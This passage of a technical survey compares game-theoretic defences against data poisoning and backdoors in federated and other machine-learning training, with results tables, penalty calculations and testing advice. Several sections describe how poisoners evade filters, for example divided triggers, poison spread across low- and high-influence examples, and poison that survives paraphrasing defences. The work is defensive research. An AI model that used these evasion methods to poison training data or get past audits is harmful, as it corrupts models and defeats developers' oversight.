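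The method depends on all the attackers sharing one trigger. Jia and colleagues varied the trigger's size but not the number of different triggers. If two groups planted different backdoors and the search found only one, the other group could keep most of its weight. A participant who only made the model less accurate would also keep most of its weight, because its model would contain no backdoor.

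Jia and colleagues prove a limit on how far an attack can move the model's parameters, but the proof requires strongly convex losses, which the networks in their experiments don't have. It also assumes that the attack changes each participant's share of the total weight by at most a fraction r, where r is the sum of the attackers' poison fractions. If six attackers each add 10% poison, r is 0.6, so each attacker must keep at least 40% of its usual share. The theorem therefore doesn't apply when the server excludes these attackers completely, as the defence is meant to do.

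### Learning a defence in a simulator

FedBBA and FedGame fix the form of the defence in advance. In *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2023) instead train a policy that chooses the defence's settings in each round. They divide attacks into uncertain ones, which the server has trained against but may not face, and unknown ones, which it has never seen.

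The usual way to handle several possible attackers is a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The server commits to the policy that does best on average, given how likely each type of attacker is. This policy stays the same throughout training, even though the attacker's updates gradually reveal its type. Pan and colleagues therefore look for a policy that is a good starting point for adjustment. If θ describes the starting policy, the server actually uses

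θ′ = θ + η × (the direction in which its recent observations suggest improvement)

where η is the size of the adjustment. The server chooses θ to get the best average result from θ′, while each type of attacker plays its best response to θ′. They call this solution a meta-Stackelberg equilibrium. The attackers have to respond during practice, because otherwise a learning attacker could find a way around the adjusted defence later.

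Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, give the fullest account of how to do this. The policy sets three numbers in each round: a limit on the size of each update, the share of extreme values to trim before averaging, and the strength of a clean-up that removes backdoors from the finished model. The work has two main stages:

- **Before training**, the server builds a simulated federation of ten participants. It generates artificial images from one or two hundred real ones, and practises against many attacks. Some attackers follow fixed rules, and others use reinforcement learning to get better at beating the defence.
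- **During training**, the server keeps adjusting the policy for the first 50 rounds on MNIST or 100 on CIFAR-10. It can't measure the true results on private data, so it estimates them from its artificial images and from whatever it can reconstruct from the participants' updates.

Both stages are necessary. Under one attack on MNIST, the model reached 61% accuracy with practice alone, 41% with adjustment alone and 90% with both. The quality of the simulator also matters. With 20 real images instead of 100, two digits were missing from the sample and accuracy fell to 69%.

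The main comparison used 100 participants and the CIFAR-10 dataset. Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary images, then the backdoor's success rate. The middle column combines FLTrust with a separate clean-up of the finished model, which Li and colleagues tuned by hand.

| Attack | Plain averaging | FLTrust with clean-up | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% / 10.0% | 71.0% / 10.6% | 70.5% / 10.0% |
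| Lowering accuracy (IPM) | 13.7% / 3.1% | 66.6% / 9.7% | 68.6% / 6.4% |
| Ordinary backdoor | 71.4% / 100% | 71.0% / 10.6% | 71.1% / 1.4% |
| Backdoor with a divided trigger | 70.1% / 78.2% | 66.2% / 99.5% | 67.0% / 28.4% |
| Divided trigger plus lowering accuracy (LMP) | 11.2% / 18.2% | 60.3% / 84.2% | 69.3% / 21.4% |

The learned policy barely reduces performance when there is no attack, and it does much better against the divided trigger, in which each attacker plants only one piece of the pattern. But the policy was trained against every attack in the table, at least separately, and all of those attacks followed fixed rules. The results therefore show the value of tuning several defences together but provide little evidence about the game between attacker and defender.

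A second policy, which was trained against attackers that learn, provides better evidence about the game. On MNIST, a backdoor attack that used reinforcement learning succeeded 21% of the time against it, compared with 90% against an earlier defence called CRFL and 99% against Krum. The policy also did slightly better against two adaptive attacks that were not used in its training than against the one that was. But one of the two was a restricted version of the training attack, so it was probably easier to stop.

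The policy was much weaker when the server lacked information about the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor with an unknown trigger still worked almost half the time at the end of training. When the server knew the trigger but not the target class, the defence was unstable because it sometimes protected the wrong class. Reconstructing participants' images and searching for the trigger helped considerably, but some participants may object to a server trying to recover their private data, even though Li and colleagues blur the reconstructed images.

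Li and colleagues prove that a method using second derivatives gets within ε of a point where neither side can gain much from a small change in strategy. The method needs about 1/ε² steps with 1/ε⁴ samples each, so halving ε takes 64 times as many samples in total. In their experiments, they used a simpler method without second derivatives to save computation, so the proof does not cover the algorithm they tested. The proof also assumes that whatever helps one side hurts the other, which fits backdoor attacks badly.

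A further result limits how much worse the policy can do against an unseen attack, based on how much that attack differs from those the policy practised against. It measures the difference by comparing the probabilities of exact sequences of updates, so two attacks that never send exactly the same update count as completely different, even if their updates are nearly identical. In that case the limit gives no useful assurance.

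### Choosing among the methods

| | FedBBA | FedGame | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assumes about the attacker | Its updates look unusual, and harm is proportional to poison | It plants a backdoor that the server can find | It resembles an attacker in the simulator |
| Extra computing | A search for outliers and clustering in every round | A trigger search in every round, and 0.148 seconds per participant for scores | At least 200,000 simulated rounds for MNIST and 500,000 for CIFAR-10, then adjustment during training |
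| Accuracy without an attack | Not reported | Not reported | 70.5% on CIFAR-10, against 70.8% for plain averaging |
| What the proof covers | A simplified game with an assumed suspicion score | Strongly convex losses | A slower algorithm than the one tested |

The simulated rounds take less computation than real ones because they involve only ten participants. The server can run them before training begins, then adjust the policy during training while it waits for participants to reply, which Li and colleagues say can take up to ten minutes per round.

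Wehbi and colleagues describe FedGame as related work but do not test FedBBA against it. The published attack success rates are not directly comparable, because a clean model scores about 10% on FedGame's measure and zero on FedBBA's. A rate of about 10% could therefore indicate no backdoor in the FedGame study but a weak one in the FedBBA study.

FedGame has the best evidence for a developer who mainly fears a single backdoor, particularly if attackers could outnumber honest participants. It would need a separate limit on the size of updates to protect overall accuracy. The learned policy is worth using only if the developer expects several kinds of attack at once and can build a realistic simulator. In all three methods, attackers lose only influence over the model, and the simulated attackers keep attacking however little they achieve. If participants also have pay or a deposit to lose,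 the developer could treat a low weight or score as a reason for a closer check, as it could with removal by a filter.

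## Testing the model and finding where it fails

Most of the defences described so far did well against attackers who followed a script. A real poisoner may study the defence first, and may want something that the game leaves out. Before relying on a defence, a developer should therefore do the following:

1. Attack it with testers who know exactly how it works.
2. Vary the assumed gain, detection probability and false-accusation rate, and check whether the recommended penalty still works.
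3. Measure the model's accuracy with the defence running and nobody attacking.
4. Measure what the defence does to honest contributors with unusual data.
5. Compare it with a simple fixed defence that has the same budget.

### Attackers who know the rule

The standards for the first test come from research on a related problem, in which attackers alter inputs to fool a trained model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that testers build after the designers have fully specified the defence. If the designers then change the defence, the testers have to build a new attack. Testers should also try several attacks and count the most successful one for each input. If one attack fools the model on half the inputs and another fools it on the other half, each succeeds 50% of the time, but an attacker who picks the right one for each input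 always succeeds.

An adaptive attack, which uses knowledge of the defence, may fail only because the testers built it badly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats it as a warning sign when such an attack does no better than one that ignores the defence. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), which concerns false entries in the documents that a system looks up, not in its training data, attackers who knew the defence did no better than those who didn't. But none of the informed attacks beat the ordinary one even with the defence switched off, and one of them could not produce any poison for 40 of its 72 targets, so the result is weak evidence that the defence works.

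In recent tests on poisoned training data, evading detection weakened some attacks much more than others. *TraceGuard* (2026) filters poison out of collections of captioned images. When attackers altered the images to evade the filter, their attacks became so weak that they succeeded less than 10% of the time even without it. In *Attacking and Securing Community Detection*, an attacker who expected the defence also chose weaker, better-hidden changes, but these kept between about a quarter and two-thirds of the effect the attack had when there was no defence.

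In other tests, the attacker gave up less to evade detection. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a defence for models that summarise text, which includes a filter that looks for training examples with an unusual influence on the model. The filter found 90.4% of the poison at first, but only 73.8% once the attackers spread it across examples with high and low influence. A second check, on the finished model, still caught every poisoned model. Their average score was 8.1 against a threshold of 7.5, though, which leaves little margin if an attacker tries to evade both checks at once.

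In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built poison that survived 11 data-level defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. The probability of detecting such an attack before training is close to zero, so the smallest penalty that would deter it is very large. Draganov and colleagues recommend examining the model's internal workings and auditing it after training, and a developer should do both before release.

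An average success rate can also hide the attacks that matter most. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to averaging over randomly chosen targets, and show how to use a clean model to predict which targets are easy or hard to poison. A developer should test the easiest targets separately, since an attacker who can choose among several will probably pick an easy one.

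### Varying the estimates

In the first penalty example, an attack gains 20 and costs 1. At a detection probability of 0.5, a penalty of 18 just deters it. If the true probability is 0.3, the attacker expects

0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 18 − 1 = 7.6

and therefore attacks. Each percentage point by which the developer overestimates detection is worth 0.38 to the attacker, because it makes the attacker 1% more likely to keep the 20 and 1% less likely to pay the 18.

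To choose a margin, the developer should write down a plausible range for each estimate and calculate the penalty needed at the unfavourable end.

| Attacker's gain | Penalty needed if p = 0.5 | If p = 0.3 | If p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 43 | 75 |
| 30 | 28 | 67 | 115 |
| 40 | 38 | 90 | 155 |

False accusations limit how large the margin can be. With the earlier pay of 10 for work that costs 2, honest contributors will accept a penalty of up to 150 if the checks wrongly accuse 5% of them, 70 if they accuse 10%, and 43 if they accuse 15%. A penalty of 68 therefore works even if all three estimates are wrong at once, as long as the gain is at most 30, the detection probability is at least 0.3 and the false-accusation rate is at most 10%. But the larger penalty also reduces what honest contributors earn. At a false-accusation rate of 5%, raising it from 18 to 68 lowers their average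 gain per job from 6.6 to 4.1.

If no penalty covers the whole range, the developer can try to narrow the range with a larger test. After the earlier test, in which the checks caught 10 of 20 planted attacks, deterring an attacker with a gain of 30 could take a penalty of 77. Catching 50 of 100 would raise the lower limit on p from 27% to about 40% and reduce the penalty needed to about 43. The larger test only helps if the staff who plant the poison try to evade the checks.

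Audit schedules need a margin too, because the best schedule often leaves the attacker indifferent between several targets. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds, while the attacker gains 3 from the first or 1 from the second. The best plan is to guard the first with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25. The attacker's expected gain is then 0.75 from either target. The plan relies on the attacker choosing the first, which gives the defender an expected loss of 0.25.

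If the first target is really worth 2.9 to the attacker, the attacker chooses the second target and the defender loses 0.75. The defender could instead guard the targets with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. This raises the expected loss on the first target from 0.25 to 0.3, but the attacker keeps choosing that target as long as it is worth more than about 2.33.

This fragility is common. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) tested randomly generated games with five targets and an attacker who could observe the defender only a limited number of times. The theoretically best commitment did very badly on average, while one with a margin did much better and was as easy to compute. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) builds in the margin by assuming that the attacker usually picks the better target but sometimes makes a mistake. The resulting plan differs only slightly from the standard one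 but is much more robust, even when the attacker's mistakes don't follow the assumed pattern. However, the game has only one round, so the attacker cannot learn. With several defenders, such as developers who share a data supplier, small errors can also change how the defenders respond to one another. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus, 2022) shows that an approximate equilibrium resistant to such errors always exists.

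### Costs to honest contributors

A defence runs all the time, while attacks may be rare. If it lowers accuracy by 1 point in every training run and prevents a loss of 20 points in each run that is attacked, it is worthwhile only if attackers attack more than one run in 20. The developer therefore needs to measure accuracy with the defence on and nobody attacking.

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tests eight ways of combining updates, using medical data from groups of four to six hospitals or regions. Some rules do not apply to groups this small. Krum needs at least five participants to withstand one attacker, and the related rule Bulyan needs seven.

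Malkani also measured which honest hospitals lost influence. Several robust rules that ignore dataset size discounted whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. In the heart disease data, this was the smallest, a Swiss hospital with 6% of the patients, but in the other two datasets the rules tended to discount larger contributors. A developer therefore cannot protect unusual contributors just by watching the small ones. Weighting hospitals by size caused a different problem in the skin data, where one centre held 53% of the images and alone determined the result under two of the weighted rules, even when every hospital was honest.

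Malkani also paired each attack with a run that left the attacking hospital out completely, which shows how much accuracy a ban can recover. When the largest skin-image centre attacked, the rules that ignore size lost 7.5–10.4 points of accuracy because its honest data was missing, and another 2.3–3.8 points because of the attack. Banning the centre could have recovered only the loss from the attack. The same control would help explain FedGame's lower accuracy on CIFAR-10.

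### Comparing with simpler defences

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested three standard defences for models that predict numbers, such as loan interest rates, and compared each with using no defence. The attackers had not seen the defences, but they weighed the damage they could do against the risk of looking suspicious. When the attackers cared mostly about staying hidden, most of the defences increased prediction error. In one constructed example, a defence discarded several honest points and none of the poisoned ones.

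The next test compares the game's solution with a simple rule that uses the same number of audits and the same amount of computing and trusted data. In the earlier example, the developer has one audit per round, the two data sources are worth 10 and 4 to the attacker, and the penalty is 5. The table compares the schedule that solves this game with one that splits audits evenly between the sources.

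| True values of the two sources | Attacker's best payoff under the game's schedule | Under an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 4, as assumed | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| 7 and 7 | 2.5 | 1 |

The game's schedule is much better than an even split if the developer has judged the sources' values correctly, but worse if the sources are in fact equally valuable. A developer who cannot tell which source attackers want more should split the audits evenly.

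A fair comparison also uses the best available filter for the simple defence. In Ou's experiments, a fixed filter of a better type beat the best random mix of filters of a worse type. Testing the game's solution only against a weak fixed filter would have hidden this.

### When the model describes the wrong attacker

An attacker who values harm above money may ignore a penalty that would deter anyone else. One symptom is that attacks continue at the same rate after the developer raises the penalty, from accounts that never try to collect their pay. For a gain G, cost c and penalty F, deterrence requires a detection probability of at least

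(G − c)/(G + F)

If success is worth 1,000 to the attacker and honest contributors will accept a penalty of at most 150, the developer has to catch 87% of attacks to deter them. When that is unrealistic, the developer should stop relying on deterrence and limit how much any one contributor can change the model. The developer should do the same with anonymous web data, because there is nobody to penalise.

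A developer can also misjudge what the attacker wants to damage. *Fairis* (2026) considers attackers who make a shared model treat groups of people unfairly while keeping its accuracy almost unchanged. These attackers' updates look normal to defences that search for outliers, because such defences measure distance and not fairness. The symptom is that the model's results for one group, product or topic shift while its overall accuracy stays stable. The remedy is to measure these results directly and base the defence on whichever one the attacker is trying to change.

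An attacker whom the developer has not thought of is harder to notice. Few detections may mean that penalties are working, or that poisoners are evading the checks, as the skilled ones did in PoCQ. Planting poison can help the developer tell which, because a check that misses planted poison is probably missing real attacks too. The developer should also reserve part of the audit budget for contributions chosen completely at random, so that some checks do not depend on the model's predictions. If these random checks find poison where the model predicts none, the model leaves out an attacker, or several who are colluding.

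Roussillon and Loiseau's method for several types of attacker still needs limits on what each type could gain. It also cannot prepare for a type missing from both the defender's list and the examples the method learns from. A developer can estimate this danger by designing the defence without one known type of attack and then testing it against that type.

### When the attacker misleads a defender who learns

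A defender who does not know the attacker's values might try to learn them from its behaviour, but the attacker can mislead it. In the example of Gan and colleagues, suppose the attacker acts as if both targets were worth 1. The defender believes this and guards each target half the time. The attacker then attacks the first target, which it actually values at 3, and gains 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 on average, twice what it would gain by behaving honestly. The defender's loss also doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5. The attacker can keep up the pretence throughout, because an attacker that valued the targets equally might also attack the first.

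Gan and colleagues prove that, in security games of this kind, the attacker can always do as well as possible by imitating an attacker whose behaviour leads the defender to play its maximin strategy, the one that limits the defender's loss against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have calculated this strategy without knowing anything about the attacker, so it gains nothing from learning.

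A patient poisoner could exploit a developer's audit policy in the same way, by spending months poisoning sources it cares little about so that the developer moves audits there. A warning sign is that the estimated attacker comes to value each target by how much attacking it harms the developer. The developer should then check whether learning about the attacker has produced better results than the maximin strategy.

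The remedy is for the defender to commit in advance to a policy, a rule for how it will respond to whatever it learns. For example, the defender could announce that whenever an even split looks best, it will guard the second target with probability 0.49 instead of 0.5. An attacker who wants to keep pretending to value both targets equally must then attack the second one. It gains 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would get by behaving honestly.

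Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding the defender's best policy against a finite list of possible attackers. The best policy is the one that preserves, in the worst case, the largest share of the payoff the defender would get against an honest attacker. Under this policy, every attacker on the list does best by behaving according to its true values. In randomly generated games, ignoring manipulation usually reduced the defender's payoff only slightly. The loss was far larger when the list included an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, because the others could then imitate that attacker. The best policy recovered much of this loss, and sometimes nearly all of it.

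These results assume that the attacker keeps up the pretence indefinitely, and they ignore losses while the defender is learning. In practice, pretending can hurt the attacker. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) limits how much the other player can distort what the leader sees, and proves that a simple learning rule then does about as well as any rule can in the worst case. In one example, the manipulation helped the leader because it partly cancelled an error in the leader's estimates. The proofs cover only one mathematically convenient class of games.

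A developer can test a learning defence by simulating an attacker that plans many rounds ahead. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) provides a benchmark, which is the most an opponent could earn by committing to a strategy against a player who always gives the best response. A learning rule is manipulable if some opponent can keep earning more than this benchmark when playing against it.

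### When the game is too simple

An equilibrium strategy protects the defender only against attacks that the game includes. In the game of Sagduyu and colleagues, the attacker chooses whether to attack but not how many vehicles to take over, so the analysis could miss a better attack that uses a different number. They also leave accuracy on ordinary messages out of the defender's payoff, because the defence barely affected it in their tests. This omission is reasonable as long as the effect stays small.

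Take the earlier case in which an attack costs 0.2 and succeeds 60% of the time without the defence and 10% with it. Defending 80% of the time makes this attack worth nothing. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker can take over more vehicles at a cost of 0.25, which raises the success rates to 80% and 15%. The larger attack is worth

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.15 − 0.25 = 0.03

so it pays to attack after all.

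The model has failed if an attack on the real system gives the attacker a higher payoff than the equilibrium allows. To look for such an attack, the developer should hold the defence fixed and search the full training process for the attacker's best response. If the search finds a better attack, the developer should add it to the game, solve the game again and repeat the search. In this example, adding the new attack raises the defence rate needed for deterrence from 80% to about 85%. The search must maximise what a real attacker would want, which FedGame's simulated attackers do not do.

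### Worst-case defence or a theory of motives

These failures have led some researchers to prepare for the worst attack instead of modelling motives. The best argument for doing so is in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023). Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld study people who change their own data to get a favourable decision, such as a loan, if the change costs them less than the decision is worth. The learner has to estimate that cost. They prove that for any two different estimates, however close, there is a set of cases in which a classifier that is perfect under one estimate is wrong half the time under the other. Such cases may be rare, but a developer who trains only once cannot learn from the mistake. They recommend choosing the classifier that does best against the worst cost in a plausible range.

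The best argument for modelling motives is that a worst-case defence wastes effort on attacks nobody wants to make. In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) trained image classifiers to withstand small changes to their inputs. Worst-case training prepares for an attacker who wants any error at all. Their alternative, strategic training, prepares only for the errors a particular kind of attacker would want. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle pictures. Here, strategic training assumes the attacker wants the model to mistake animals for vehicles or vice versa.

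| Training | No attack | Attacker wants animals and vehicles confused | Attacker wants any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Strategic | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |
| Worst-case | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |

Worst-case training loses 13.3 points when nobody attacks, and strategic training loses 8. Under attack, strategic training does 6 points better than worst-case training if the developer has judged the attacker's motive correctly, but 12.1 points worse if the attacker wants any error. Strategic training therefore does better on average under attack only if the developer is at least about two-thirds sure of the motive.

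Ehrenberg and colleagues tested a hedge for developers who expect one specific attacker, which was to train mostly against that attacker and sometimes against others. This reduced the losses from a wrong guess and kept some of the gain from a right one. But worst-case training did better against the most damaging unexpected attacker.

Both studies concern changes to the data that a finished model classifies, so they don't show how large the gains or losses would be when training data is poisoned. Worst-case defences against poisoning also rest on assumptions, but these are about what attackers can do rather than what they want. Zhang and colleagues found that poison designed for ordinary training did not work against adversarial training, a worst-case method. An attacker who knew about the method could still poison it, for example by making a kind of change that the training did not cover.

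The two sides are closer than they seem, since both can work with a range of plausible motives instead of one. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld advise making the range no wider than necessary, because a wider one makes a good classifier harder to find. A fairly narrow range may be reasonable for paid annotators, whose wages and accounts the developer knows. For a single training run on web data, a developer has little basis for excluding any motive and should usually prepare for the worst. Many developers use both kinds of data, and can set penalties for the attackers they understand while limiting the damage others could do.
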